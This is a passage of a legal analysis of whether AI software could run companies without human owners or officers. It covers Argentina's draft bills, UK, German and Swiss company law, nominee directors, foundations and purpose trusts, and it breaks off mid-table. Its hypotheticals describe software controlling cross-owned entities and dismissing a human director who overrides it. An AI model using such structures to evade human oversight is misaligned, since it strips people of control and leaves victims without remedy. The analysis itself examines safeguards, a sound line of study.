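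Argentina's current law does not provide for a company without persons behind it, whether humans or companies represented by humans, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace that law, which dates from 1972. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts the bill with Milei's pitch for a "non-human corporation", an entity run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026).

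Article 14 of the Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) would create the "automated company", which does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations. The company would have to declare this in its bylaws and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would still need owners and directors. If the software harmed someone, the company would be liable with its own assets, but article 14 requires neither minimum capital nor insurance.

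Articles 258 to 265 would create a separate form for DAOs, which may be wholly or partly autonomous. A DAO runs on a "protocol", the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. Article 260 would require it to have at least one human legal representative, whose appointment goes on the public register and who acts for the DAO whenever a transaction needs a human.

The representative is liable only for harm that results from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the bylaws or the competent body's instructions. If the protocol counts as that body, a representative who refused a lawful but foolish instruction might owe the company damages, and the job would be more to carry out the software's decisions than to supervise it.

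Each DAO also needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and arranges the registration. Stanciuc reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for obligations at formation, but the subheading of Stanciuc's article describes a human "on the hook" for the company's debts. The liability in article 262 is much narrower than that. Suppose Dana is the promoter and owes a lawyer $3,000 for drafting the documents. Until the DAO is registered, the lawyer can pursue everything she owns. After registration, the DAO takes over the bill and Dana no longer owes it. A tenant injured by a faulty boiler a year later could not rely on the promoter's unlimited liability. The promoter may not have to be human, since article 261 refers only to a "person", whereas article 260 specifies human persons.

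### Whether Argentine shareholders would be optional

Article 1 of the draft defines a company as one or more persons who undertake to contribute to it. Persons include other companies, and article 24 expressly lets one single-member company be a member of another. A company would therefore not need human shareholders of its own, as is already the case in Delaware. Articles 24 to 27, which cover relations between companies, do not forbid two companies from owning each other. Bayern's cross-ownership might therefore work in Argentina, although each company would have to contribute something to the other.

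The DAO articles come closer to allowing an entity without owners. A DAO's founding document must identify the promoter and the legal representative, but the list of required contents does not include an initial member, and the promoter need not become one. A registry might therefore accept a DAO before anyone holds a token. The special grounds for dissolution in article 265 cover a protocol that can never run again, permanent loss of access to it, and a change that removes the checks on members' identity. They do not include a lack of members.

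One objection to this reading is that the draft's general rules, including article 1, apply to DAOs wherever they are compatible with the form. An Argentine judge would face a version of Bayern and Scherer's dispute over whether a definition can determine how long a company lasts. Article 2 would support Bayern's position because, in cases of doubt, it makes the law's rules defaults that the bylaws may change.

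Other provisions would make an ownerless company less attractive to someone with bad intentions. A DAO's protocol must keep every token linked to an identified holder, or the DAO can lose its registration. Article 20 bans people from lending their names as members, and article 21 gives those who do so unlimited liability. Article 3 lets a court disregard the separate legal status of a company that frustrates other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud. The court can hold liable the company's members, its controllers, or anyone who in bad faith made the abuse possible. That could include a founder who had left, if the court could establish the founder's bad faith.

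### Critics and the government's retreat

Fernando Tomeo objected in a newspaper column, *Milei vs. Harari* (2026), that innovation should not become an excuse to weaken principles that had worked for decades. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics of the bill also raised concerns about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. The draft partly addresses laundering, at least for DAOs. Besides the identity checks, a DAO that must register with the financial intelligence unit has to appoint one of its representatives as compliance officer. The liability objection is stronger, because an automated company with few assets could leave its victims with almost no compensation.

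The bill then stalled until August, when the governing bloc reopened the committee debate (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads that bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. The draft already required a human representative for every DAO, although iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) presents the announcement as the end of the fully automated DAO. Article 14 was weaker because it did not name anyone responsible for an automated company's software.

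Bullrich's proposal may not ensure human supervision. She promised that "physical" people would bear responsibility, but she also suggested that the management body include at least one legal person able to control automated systems. If a company can serve in that role, one company run by software could supervise another. The senators had not settled the wording when she spoke.

### The rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies

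Marcela Pagano, a national deputy, agrees that the old law needs modernising but objects to diluting responsibility. Her slogan is a company in 24 hours "but without phantom companies". Her bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would require every company to have at least one responsible, identifiable human domiciled in Argentina.

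For an automated company, that person is responsible for the lawful operation of the software and for tax, labour and consumer obligations. The company must keep records that let an authority reconstruct important automated decisions, and larger or riskier companies must carry liability insurance. If a company enters its critical algorithms in a voluntary register, courts would presume that the responsible person had been diligent. These duties would make the post much riskier than that of a DAO representative under the government's draft. A paid stand-in with no property might still accept it, and a victim would then rely more on the insurance than on the stand-in's liability.

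If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the company's limited liability is suspended for debts that arise during the vacancy. Members and managers who tolerated the vacancy owe those debts personally. Dana therefore risks serious personal liability while she owns Elm House. If she has left and Elm House has no members or managers, nobody is personally liable. If Oak House is the only member, a creditor can reach Oak House's assets but has no one else to pursue beyond it.

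Pagano's DAO rules cover more people. To rely on limited liability, a DAO must have a human contact in Argentina and identify its beneficial owners. If a DAO operates anonymously, anyone who governed the protocol in practice or profited from it has unlimited liability for its debts. Dana could still avoid liability if she had given up both control and profit.

| Form | Members required | Human manager or representative required | Software management allowed | Grounds of dissolution |
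|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO, 2021 version | At least one | No | Yes, by the smart contract alone | A year of inactivity, no lawful purpose, or events in the contract; no special rule for a lack of members |
| Wyoming DAO since 2022 | At least one | A human must have control | Yes, together with the members | A year of inactivity, withdrawal of all members, or no human in control |
| Argentine government draft, automated company | At least one person, who may be a company | Article 14 names none | Yes, for ordinary operations | No special grounds in article 14 |
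| Argentine government draft, DAO | Probably at least one | Yes, a legal representative | Yes, wholly or partly | Failure or loss of the protocol, or removal of identity checks |
| Pagano bill, automated company | No special rule | Yes, a person responsible for compliance | Yes, for ordinary operations | No special grounds |
| Pagano bill, DAO | No special rule, but it must identify its beneficial owners | Yes, a contact person | Yes, through its protocol | No special grounds |

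Both Argentine texts remain bills. In August, iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. Milei has since called a special session of Congress for December to consider eleven topics. Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026) and APFDigital's *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026) name six of them, including the 2027 budget, electoral reform and incentives for large investments. The company bill is not among those six. Pagano signed her bill alone and would need other deputies' support to pass it.

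## Company law in the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland

British, German and Swiss law already require a human to hold office in an ordinary limited company, much like the responsible human Pagano wants for Argentine companies. All three also make it harder than American LLC law does for a company to lose its last owner. Bayern and colleagues compared these countries with the United States in 2017 and found no company form in them as flexible as the LLC. British law has changed since then, and one of their statements about Germany looks mistaken.

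A company with no human owner can still have a human officer, such as a hired director, so each country's rules on owners and on officers need to be considered separately.

### British companies

Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a UK company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* add that one company therefore cannot be the sole director of another. A human who becomes a director by virtue of another office also meets the requirement, and the notes give the Archbishop of Canterbury as an example. The director must be at least 16 but need not own any of the company.

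Elm House would not dissolve automatically if its only human director left, but the Secretary of State could order it to appoint another by a deadline one to three months away. If the company ignored the order, it and every officer in default would commit an offence. A company run only by software might have no officers, so only the company could be fined.

Section 136 of the Companies Act 2006 prohibits a company from holding shares in its holding company, and any transfer of such shares to it is void. If Oak House Ltd owned Elm House Ltd, Elm House could not also own Oak House, so Bayern's cross-ownership would fail. Section 690 also prevents a company from buying back its shares if nobody else would then hold any ordinary shares.

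But the act lets a company's only shareholder be another company. Elm House Ltd could belong to one of two Delaware LLCs that owned each other, if Britain recognised that LLC as a company. Elm House would then have a shareholder, as British law requires, but no human owner anywhere above it.

A UK company's only human director might be outvoted, for example if the other two directors are foreign companies run by software. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* provided that any appointment of a non-human director would be void, subject to exceptions that ministers could create. Bayern and colleagues expected the ban to take effect, but so far the government has brought it into force only for limited purposes, and companies can still serve as directors.

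*Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a transition plan that the British registry Companies House updated in August 2026, gives no date for the change. It describes a partial ban, under which a British company could still be a director if all its own directors were humans who had verified their identities, but a foreign company could not. Priya's fellow directors would then have humans on their own boards.

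The natural-person rule matters because a human behind a corporate director can escape a director's duties. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall* (2006) summarises a case in which one company was a director of another. The court held that the man who controlled the corporate director was not himself a director, because he had taken no step to act as one. He therefore had no duty to ensure that the company kept proper books.

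Since 18 November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identities, and existing directors had to verify theirs over the next year. About 90 per cent of live companies had complied by November 2026, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). If the checks work, software can no longer register an invented director and would have to find a real person willing to take the post.

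The penalties for ignoring the checks are mild. An unverified director commits an offence, but the director's acts remain valid under section 167M, so a lease signed for Elm House would still bind the company. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports the agency's first convictions for these offences. The three directors were fined £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and a surcharge.

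### A British partnership that needs no director

Software can control a limited liability partnership (LLP) more easily than a company. An LLP is also a legal person, but it has no board, and its members run it under a private agreement. It must have at least two members, and all of them may be companies.

Bayern and colleagues suggest that two companies could form an LLP and agree that a program's outputs count as the LLP's decisions. The members would still have a few statutory tasks, such as authenticating the accounts. If both members were British companies, each would need a human director. If they were Delaware LLCs that owned each other, the LLP might have no human owner or officer at any level. Bayern and colleagues do not discuss this arrangement, but the rules they cite do not appear to exclude it. Such an LLP may be the closest British equivalent of a cross-owned Elm House.

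Identity checks might eventually become an obstacle to an LLP controlled by software. They already apply to LLP members, but the current process is for individuals. In *Companies House reform*, Mishcon de Reya expects that corporate directors, and companies that control other companies, will later have to name a human "relevant officer" who goes through the checks. If the government extended this requirement to corporate members of LLPs, the software would have to find a human for the role.

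Bayern and colleagues also consider an LLP whose two members leave simultaneously. The LLP statute does not expressly require the partnership to stop trading. It makes a member personally liable for letting the business continue for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no members would remain. A creditor could still ask a court to wind the LLP up, even if it was solvent. With no members to authenticate its accounts, the LLP would also miss its filings, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues regard this arrangement as unstable and think an LLP that keeps two members is more likely to succeed.

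### A German company that owns itself

One person can form a Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung (GmbH), Germany's limited liability company, and that person need not be human. Bayern and colleagues write that the founder must be human, but the section they quote requires only "one person or several persons", and German companies routinely own GmbHs as subsidiaries. A GmbH, like a British company, can therefore have a shareholder that no human owns.

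German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH can exist without members, as a "Kein-Mann-GmbH" (no-man GmbH). This could happen if the only shareholder died and left the shares to the company, or if the company acquired all its own shares during the shareholder's lifetime. Section 33 of the GmbH statute allows a company to acquire its own shares only if they are fully paid up and the company can cover the purchase price without reducing its share capital. A gift has no purchase price, so Dana might avoid the second condition by giving her shares to Elm House GmbH.

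Some scholars think that any transaction that would leave a GmbH without members is void. Max Hachenburg, whose article began the debate, thought that a memberless GmbH could last indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist for a transitional period but must eventually dissolve. Scholars who hold this view disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically or somebody has to start it. If somebody has to start it, software might run the company for some time before anyone does.

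One objection to a permanent Kein-Mann-GmbH is that it has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues answer that software can make them. This is a good reply, but it does not address the objection that a permanent memberless company would evade the separate law on foundations. German law already provides the foundation for property without owners, and a judge could reasonably ask why Dana had not used one.

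Section 6 of the GmbH statute is a bigger obstacle for software, because it allows only natural persons to be managing directors. Some lawyers have challenged this rule on constitutional grounds, but the challenge does not look promising because the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule for insolvency administrators in 2016. If Elm House GmbH lost its managing director, a court could appoint an emergency replacement.

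### Switzerland's stricter rules

Häusermann replied to Bayern from the standpoint of Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. He concludes that neither a Swiss stock corporation nor a Swiss LLC may be memberless, although a foundation could own the software.

A Swiss stock corporation may normally hold no more than 10 per cent of its own shares, or 20 per cent in special cases. It cannot vote those shares, so if it held all of them, nobody could vote at the legally required annual meeting. The restrictions also apply when a subsidiary holds shares in its parent, so two Swiss corporations cannot wholly own each other. Swiss LLCs face similar restrictions. But as in Britain and Germany, the shareholder can be another legal person, and the rule against memberless companies does not by itself require a human further up the chain of ownership.

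Only natural persons may sit on a Swiss corporation's board or serve as an LLC's managing officers. The board cannot delegate certain duties, including ultimate supervision of the company. Articles 718 and 814 of the Swiss Code of Obligations also require that a director or other senior officer who lives in Switzerland be able to represent the company.

Article 731b lets a court act when a company lacks a required body or when such a body has the wrong people in it. The court may set a deadline for correcting the defect, appoint the missing officer or an administrator, or dissolve the company. A shareholder or creditor can apply without proving fraud or insolvency, and the commercial registry can refer a company that fails to correct the defect. A tenant to whom Elm House owed a deposit could therefore apply as a creditor, but could not do so under section 18-802 of Delaware's LLC statute.

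Swiss law still allows software to take the daily decisions, but the human directors may be personally liable for them. A director who properly delegates management to other humans is liable only for carelessness in choosing, instructing or monitoring them. Bayern and colleagues warn that a court might deny this protection to a director who delegates to software, and treat the software's decisions as the director's own. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, but if the shareholder was itself an ownerless company, the promise would be worth only as much as that company's assets.

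Häusermann also doubts that ownerless companies will be the main use of this technology. He suggests there may be more demand for AI-run companies with human owners, since those owners will want a say in the business.

| Form | Can it continue without members? | Must a human hold office? | What can happen if the post is empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British company | No, but its only member may be a company | Yes, at least one director | The government can order an appointment and prosecute if the company ignores the order |
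| British LLP | Perhaps for a time | No, if its members are companies | It has no such post, but a creditor can seek winding up if members are missing |
| German GmbH | For a transitional period, on the prevailing view | Yes, every managing director | A court can appoint an emergency director |
| Swiss stock corporation or LLC | No, but its only member may be a company | Yes, and one representative must live in Switzerland | A court can fill the post or dissolve the company |

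### What the human director has to do

Requiring a human officeholder keeps a company under human control only if that person makes decisions or could make them. British law tries to ensure this through directors' duties. Section 173 of the Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and a director who approved whatever a program proposed would ordinarily breach this duty.

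The section has an exception for conduct that the company's constitution authorises. Dana could therefore write into Elm House's articles that the director may follow the program's outputs, much as Bayern's operating agreement does. Priya would still owe a separate duty of reasonable care, and the articles could not exempt her from liability for negligence. She could probably accept the program's figure for the rent without checking it, but she could not safely approve its plan to hide dangerous wiring.

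It is less clear who would take action against her if she did. Directors owe these duties to the company, so normally the company sues. If software controlled both Elm House and its shareholder, the company would have little reason to sue Priya for obeying the software. The duties would matter mainly if the company failed and a liquidator took over its claims, or if a government agency tried to ban her from serving as a director.

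A shadow director is a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Since 2015, directors' general duties have also applied to shadow directors, as far as they can apply. If Dana gave up her post but rewrote the program's instructions every week, and Priya always did what the program proposed, a court might well treat Dana as a shadow director. A programmer who only gave professional advice would have a defence, because such advice does not by itself make someone a shadow director.

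This rule is weakest when no human is giving instructions. A program is not a person, so it cannot be a shadow director. Another company that operated the program could be one, but a parent company does not owe the general duties to its subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors follow its instructions. Once Dana had left for good, a creditor looking for whoever instructed Priya might find only software and companies.

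Delaware also requires directors to be natural persons, but only in corporations, under section 141 of its corporation statute. However, LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation obtained a charter that gave it no board, so it had no directors for the rule to apply to. The rule doesn't cover LLCs, so in Delaware Dana would not even need a straw director. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that humans should stay in charge of corporations even if AI systems become legal persons, and that AI should be allowed to manage only private firms of other kinds, because corporations can do more harm to outsiders.

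### People who direct hundreds of companies

A straw director, usually called a "nominee director" in the business, holds the office in name while someone or something else decides. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012), a joint investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the BBC and the Guardian identified 28 nominees who fronted for more than 21,500 companies, an average of almost 770 each.

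KUNC's *The 38 Year Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012) describes a company director, Sarah Petre-Mears, whose business partner was listed as a director of at least 1,100 more companies. The reporters had set up their own offshore company, and its directors quit when the reporters asked to meet them.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that couriers had for years brought Petre-Mears batches of company papers, which she signed for cash. She passed resolutions, allotted shares and helped to open bank accounts for clients she seemed to need to know little about. Someone working 40 hours a week for 1,200 companies could give each one two minutes a week. Such an arrangement could work the same way if the client were software, since the client only sent papers and money.

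Rules that require a local human representative can create a market for nominees. Foreigners setting up a company in Singapore must hire a citizen or permanent resident as a representative, and The Edge Singapore reports that some residents have become serial directors as a result. The authorities there replied that 99 per cent of directors hold fewer than ten posts, but the remaining 1 per cent can still front for a very large number of companies. Switzerland's residence rule could create similar demand for nominees.

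A nominee director in Singapore was a director of 980 companies. Companies under him laundered more than S$5 million, according to The Star's *Jail, fine for man who registered shell companies, opened bank accounts* (2026). The authorities prosecuted him and eight other nominees in 2023, and he received four weeks in jail, a fine of S$57,000 and a five-year ban on being a director.

Singapore's courts have since become harsher. In April 2025 the High Court replaced a "silent" director's S$8,500 fine with ten months in jail, and made prison the presumptive sentence for people who take money not to supervise a company (Comsure, *Singapore judges say that bad actors, "silent" directors, will be jailed*, 2025). The police have also pursued the firms that supply nominees. Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) reports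 ten-month sentences for two people who had abetted nominees' breaches of duty. Soh's *Jail for ex-directors of corporate service provider who incorporated 109 firms* (2025) adds that their firm had incorporated 109 companies, about 16 of which received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims.

In Britain, the Insolvency Service has obtained long bans for company directors. Its *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* reports that Neville Taylor received £266,914, less than £670 per company, for becoming the sole director of more than 400 companies. In 12 of them, he made little or no attempt to secure the records and assets, and more than £7.6 million was missing when they entered liquidation. His nine-year ban began in January 2025. A director who had failed to exercise control of two companies linked to the same scheme received a four-year ban, according to Credit Connect's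 *Four-year ban for director at companies linked to fraudulent scheme* (2026).

Claiming to have followed someone else's orders does little to protect a director. The Insolvency Service's *Maximum 15-year ban for fake insolvency practitioner* reports an 11-year ban for a sole director who generally worked on the instructions of her partner, who was already disqualified from being a company director.

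The authorities caught somebody in each of these cases, usually after money had disappeared, so they are weak evidence of how likely the average nominee is to be punished. They do suggest that nominees are cheap. Taylor accepted a small fraction, per company, of the $30,000 that a nominee with little fear of prison wanted in the earlier wiring example. Singapore's new sentences may raise the price there, but nominees can move. After Britain acted against the nominees of Sark, a small Channel Island, they moved to places such as Cyprus, Dubai and Nevis. ICIJ notes that taking money to disguise a company's real ownership was not in itself illegal.

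A ban can at least disrupt many companies at once. Taylor had to leave hundreds of boards, and any British company left without a human director then needed a new one. If software ran those companies, it would have to recruit replacements, each of whom would have to pass the identity check.

### A signature and a veto

A director who can stop the software looks the same on the public register as one who only signs, and there is no difference between them under section 155. If the program at Elm House Ltd sends Priya documents each month and she simply signs and returns them, she is a straw director. If she instead sees every payment above £5,000 before it goes out, has her own access to the bank account and can suspend the program, she might still let it decide almost everything, but she could intervene, as Andon Labs did with Luna.

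Priya might also stop using her powers. Bayern and colleagues compare a director who relies on AI to a driver whose car usually steers itself, and suggest watching how often directors consult the system and how often they cite its advice to justify a decision. Burri warns in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* that the usefulness of such systems could make directors complacent and leave the software in charge in practice. If Priya has approved 500 payments without finding a mistake, she will probably check the next one less carefully, and she could become a straw director without anyone intending it.

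Priya also keeps her power only while she is a director. Section 168 of the Companies Act lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, whatever her contract provides. If Dana owns the shares, this helps to keep a human in control. If a cross-owned pair of Delaware LLCs owns them, the program in effect casts the votes, and it could dismiss Priya for overriding it and appoint someone more obedient. The removal requires 28 days' notice and a meeting at which she may speak, so she would have some time to stop a payment or alert the authorities, but she could not count on supervising the program after that.

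The human director of a German limited company (GmbH) that held all its own shares would be in a much stronger position. Shareholders normally appoint, instruct and dismiss a GmbH's managing director, but a GmbH cannot vote its own shares, so no shareholder could dismiss her. She could stop the program from running the business at any time. The company would have no owner, but it would not be an algorithmic entity by LoPucki's definition, because a human could overrule the software.

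## Foundations, purpose trusts and other ownerless structures

Property without an owner is common and lawful in many countries. Jakob (2024) counted 13,635 charitable foundations in Switzerland, none of which has an owner. Banks routinely sell loans to companies whose shares nobody holds for personal gain. Dana could use one of these forms to leave Elm House without an owner, and she would not have to rely on Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes.

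However, each form requires people or licensed firms to hold certain posts, and a court or public authority can usually fill a vacancy. Software could control such an entity securely only if the founding documents required whoever holds those posts to follow the software's instructions.

### Foundations in Switzerland and Germany

A foundation is a legal person that consists of assets committed to a purpose, roughly as Article 80 of the Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) describes it. A board manages the assets. Since July 2023 the German Civil Code has called a foundation a "legal entity without members", in the translation in Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). The purpose need not be charitable. According to POELLATH's *Gesetz zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts* (2021), a German founder may choose any lawful purpose, public or private, but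 a state authority must recognise the foundation.

Suppose Dana endows a Swiss foundation with a house and some cash to provide low-cost rented homes. The charter sets the rules for running the foundation, so it could require the board to charge whatever rent a program calculates. Häusermann suggested something similar when he wrote that a foundation could own the software. The board members, whose names appear in the commercial register, would sign the leases, and the foundation would have no shareholders who could dismiss them.

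The state could still intervene. Article 84 of the Swiss Civil Code requires an ordinary foundation's supervisory authority to ensure that the assets serve their declared purpose. Creditors, beneficiaries, donors, the founder, and current and former board members can complain to the authority if they have an interest in proper administration. The charter's clause about the program would not stop the authority from acting if the program raised rents beyond what poorer tenants could pay. In urgent cases, the authority can also have the foundation's organisation changed to protect its assets or purpose.

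An empty board would not leave an AI program in charge of a Swiss foundation, because Article 83d of the Swiss Civil Code requires the supervisory authority to act, for example by setting a deadline or appointing a board itself. If the foundation still cannot organise itself, the authority transfers its assets to another foundation with similar aims.

German states have comparable powers. Under article 12 of Bavaria's foundations act (Gesetze Bayern), the supervisory authority can demand the replacement of a board member who has grossly breached a duty, and can suspend that person in the meantime. A board member who signed all of an AI's outputs without reading them would risk suspension or replacement.

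### The Cayman foundation company

The Cayman Islands, a British territory, offers a form much closer to the one Bayern has in mind. A foundation company starts with at least one member. Section 8 of the Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025) allows it to lose all its members if its memorandum permits this and it still has at least one supervisor. Conyers (2025), a law firm, adds that this can happen at any time after formation and does not affect the company's existence or powers. American lawyers dispute whether an LLC can do the same, but the Cayman statute clearly permits it for foundation companies.

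Under the act, a supervisor is any non-member to whom the constitution gives an unconditional right to attend and vote at general meetings, even if that person has no power or duty to oversee anything. A supervisor may also be a director, and doesn't have to be human, since the act's model constitution provides for directors and supervisors that are corporations. Dana could apparently make Oak House LLC the only director and supervisor of an Elm House foundation company, and have Oak House and Ash House LLC own each other.

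The company's bylaws could serve the same purpose as Bayern's operating agreement. Section 12 obliges directors and officers to follow the bylaws as far as the law, the constitution and the company's means allow, so a bylaw could require them to charge the rent the program sets. If Dana chose a human director who ignored the bylaw, a supervisor could sue in the company's name to enforce the director's duties. If Oak House were the supervisor, the software could use such a suit to discipline the director.

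Outsiders might have no comparable way to enforce the company's purpose. A foundation company has a duty to pursue its objects only if its memorandum declares that duty and provides for people who can sue to enforce it.

The secretary is a greater obstacle to control by software. A foundation company must always have a secretary who is licensed or permitted to provide company management services in the islands. The company may not accept a gift until the secretary has given notice that there appears to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. Directors who break this rule risk five years in prison. A bylaw could require the secretary to deliver the program's documents, but it could not waive the check on gifts.

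The Grand Court can also replace directors and supervisors, change the rules for appointing them or wind the company up. It can do so if, for example, the directors "are not dealing with" the company's business. This would be hard to prove as long as Oak House kept signing leases. Dana could remove the secretary's specific right to apply to the court, but the act separately requires directors and officers to apply when there is a problem with the directors.

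### Trusts without beneficiaries

A trust is not a legal person. Its founder, the settlor, gives property to a trustee, who becomes the legal owner but must use it for others. English law generally refuses to enforce a trust that has a purpose and no beneficiaries, unless the purpose is charitable. Since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the courts have reasoned that somebody must be able to make the trustee carry out the trust. Beneficiaries can sue, and the Attorney General can act for a charity, but nobody can sue on behalf of an abstract purpose. Minor exceptions include trusts to care for particular animals or graves.

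In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), an English judge applied the rule to a substantial trust, which owned shares in the publisher of the Observer newspaper. The judge held the trust invalid because nobody could enforce its purposes, which included protecting the independence of newspapers, and because those purposes were too vague.

One solution is to appoint someone who can sue. The Cayman Islands did this with the STAR trust, which dates from a 1997 act, according to Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025). Under the *Trusts Law (2017 Revision)*, a STAR trust may have any lawful purpose that is not contrary to public policy. Only an enforcer can sue to uphold it, even if the trust has beneficiaries. Mondaq describes the same rule in the 2021 revision.

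A settlor can make a STAR trust very hard to change. Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2023) describes trusts that nobody can vary, even if all the beneficiaries agree. The trustee must still ask a court to reform the trust if its purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or obsolete and its terms provide no remedy.

The law also requires the trustee to be, or include, a company that has a trust licence or is registered as a private trust company or controlled subsidiary. Anyone who knowingly administers the trust without such a company as trustee can go to prison for up to five years. If a purpose trust has no enforcer who is fit, willing and under a duty to act, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days.

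Delaware gives founders more freedom. Section 3556 of the state's trust law, in CounselStack's copy, allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment" and sets no time limit. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. People with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer unless the trust's terms forbid it. The terms can also give one enforcer the exclusive right to sue. The section does not expressly limit the role to humans, so Oak House might hold it.

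Many other states have adopted a more restrictive model, section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code. The Vermont General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2009) limits enforcement of such a trust to 21 years. If a court decides that the trust has more property than its purpose needs, the excess normally returns to the settlor or the settlor's successors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the trust terminates after 21 years and whatever remains goes first to whoever the trust document names, so a program that had built up a property business through the trust would lose it at that point.

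States can depart from the model. The Maine Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2003) omits the 21-year limit from the provision that authorises these trusts. Oregon State Bar (2025) describes the model as too restrictive for trusts that own operating businesses, and Oregon has a separate law for stewardship trusts. These trusts let a founder pass on a company without giving control to people who profit directly from it. Humans, rather than software, run the company and can consider the interests of employees and the community.

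### An orphan company

Securitisation, which turns loans into bonds, often combines a purpose trust with a company. Suppose a bank has made $300 million of car loans. It sells them to a new Cayman company, Maple Finance Ltd, which pays for them by selling bonds. Investors want the loans to be safe from the bank's creditors if the bank fails, which is easier to arrange if the bank does not own Maple. A trust company therefore holds Maple's shares, perhaps $250 worth, on a purpose trust. Lawyers call such a company an orphan because it has no parent company. Conyers (2022) lists lender protection in corporate financing among the uses of Cayman trusts.

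Maple's directors have little to decide. Under one contract, the bank collects the monthly payments on the loans. Another requires Maple to pay its fees first, then the interest on its bonds, and then the principal. Maple promises to do no other business, and the investors promise not to seek its liquidation. After Maple has repaid the last bond, the trustee can wind it up and give the small remainder to charity.

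If Maple held rental houses instead of the loans and followed a program's outputs instead of the payment rules, it would be an orphan version of Elm House. People or licensed firms would still have to act at several points.

| Post | What the holder does | Can the documents bind the holder in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee, which must be or include a licensed or registered trust company | Holds the shares and votes on who becomes a director | Mostly, but the trustee must go to court if the purpose becomes unlawful or unworkable |
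| Enforcer | Sues a trustee who departs from the purpose | Partly, because an enforcer normally has a duty to act responsibly |
| Director, often an employee of a corporate services firm | Signs contracts and approves accounts | Partly, because a director can refuse to break the law, or resign |
| Servicer | Collects money and deals with customers | Yes, and a company that runs the program could take this role |

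The contract would be weaker for Elm House than for Maple. Investors with $300 million at stake have a strong reason to sue if Maple's directors misuse the loan payments, but tenants have no such reason to sue if Elm House's director ignores the program. Dana could make Oak House the other party to the contract, and the program could then have Oak House sue. But a court might award damages for the breach and still hesitate to make Elm House keep following a manager that its director no longer trusted.

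The trust deed could give the program more protection in the British Virgin Islands. The Government of the Virgin Islands' *Virgin Islands Special Trusts Act (Revised 2020)* (2020) requires a trustee to keep the company's shares and gives it only limited power to intervene in the company's management. The deed can also dictate whom the trustee appoints or removes as a director, so it could require the trustee to replace any director who disobeyed the program. But an interested person with a valid complaint can make the trustee intervene, and the High Court can order the trustee to dispose of the shares. The Government of the Virgin Islands' *Virgin Islands Special Trusts Act* (2020) counts an enforcer as an interested person.

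### A non-profit for Truth Terminal

At least one founder has set up an organisation to hold an AI agent's assets. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X, in 2024. Admirers and speculators sent it cryptocurrency, and *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the bot's holdings peaked at more than $50 million in 2025.

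The bot could not own any of this. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, existing law treated the cryptocurrency as Ayrey's personal property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he promised to move the wallet to a trust or similar entity. In early 2025 he set up the Truth Collective, which Walker describes as a non-profit that will own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until AI systems are legally allowed to own property.

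Ayrey has said he wants Truth Terminal to "own itself" eventually, but humans still control it. Walker reports that the bot cannot post without input from Ayrey, who steers it away from dangerous posts. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* adds that withdrawals from the wallet require approval from Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". The case shows that a founder can dedicate an organisation to an AI agent, but it does not test whether software could control one.

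### Control compared with a zero-member LLC

The power to intervene lies with different people in each of these forms.

| Form | Who can enforce the purpose? | Who can fill an empty post? | How can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss or German foundation | The state authority | The state authority | The authority can dissolve it or approve its dissolution |
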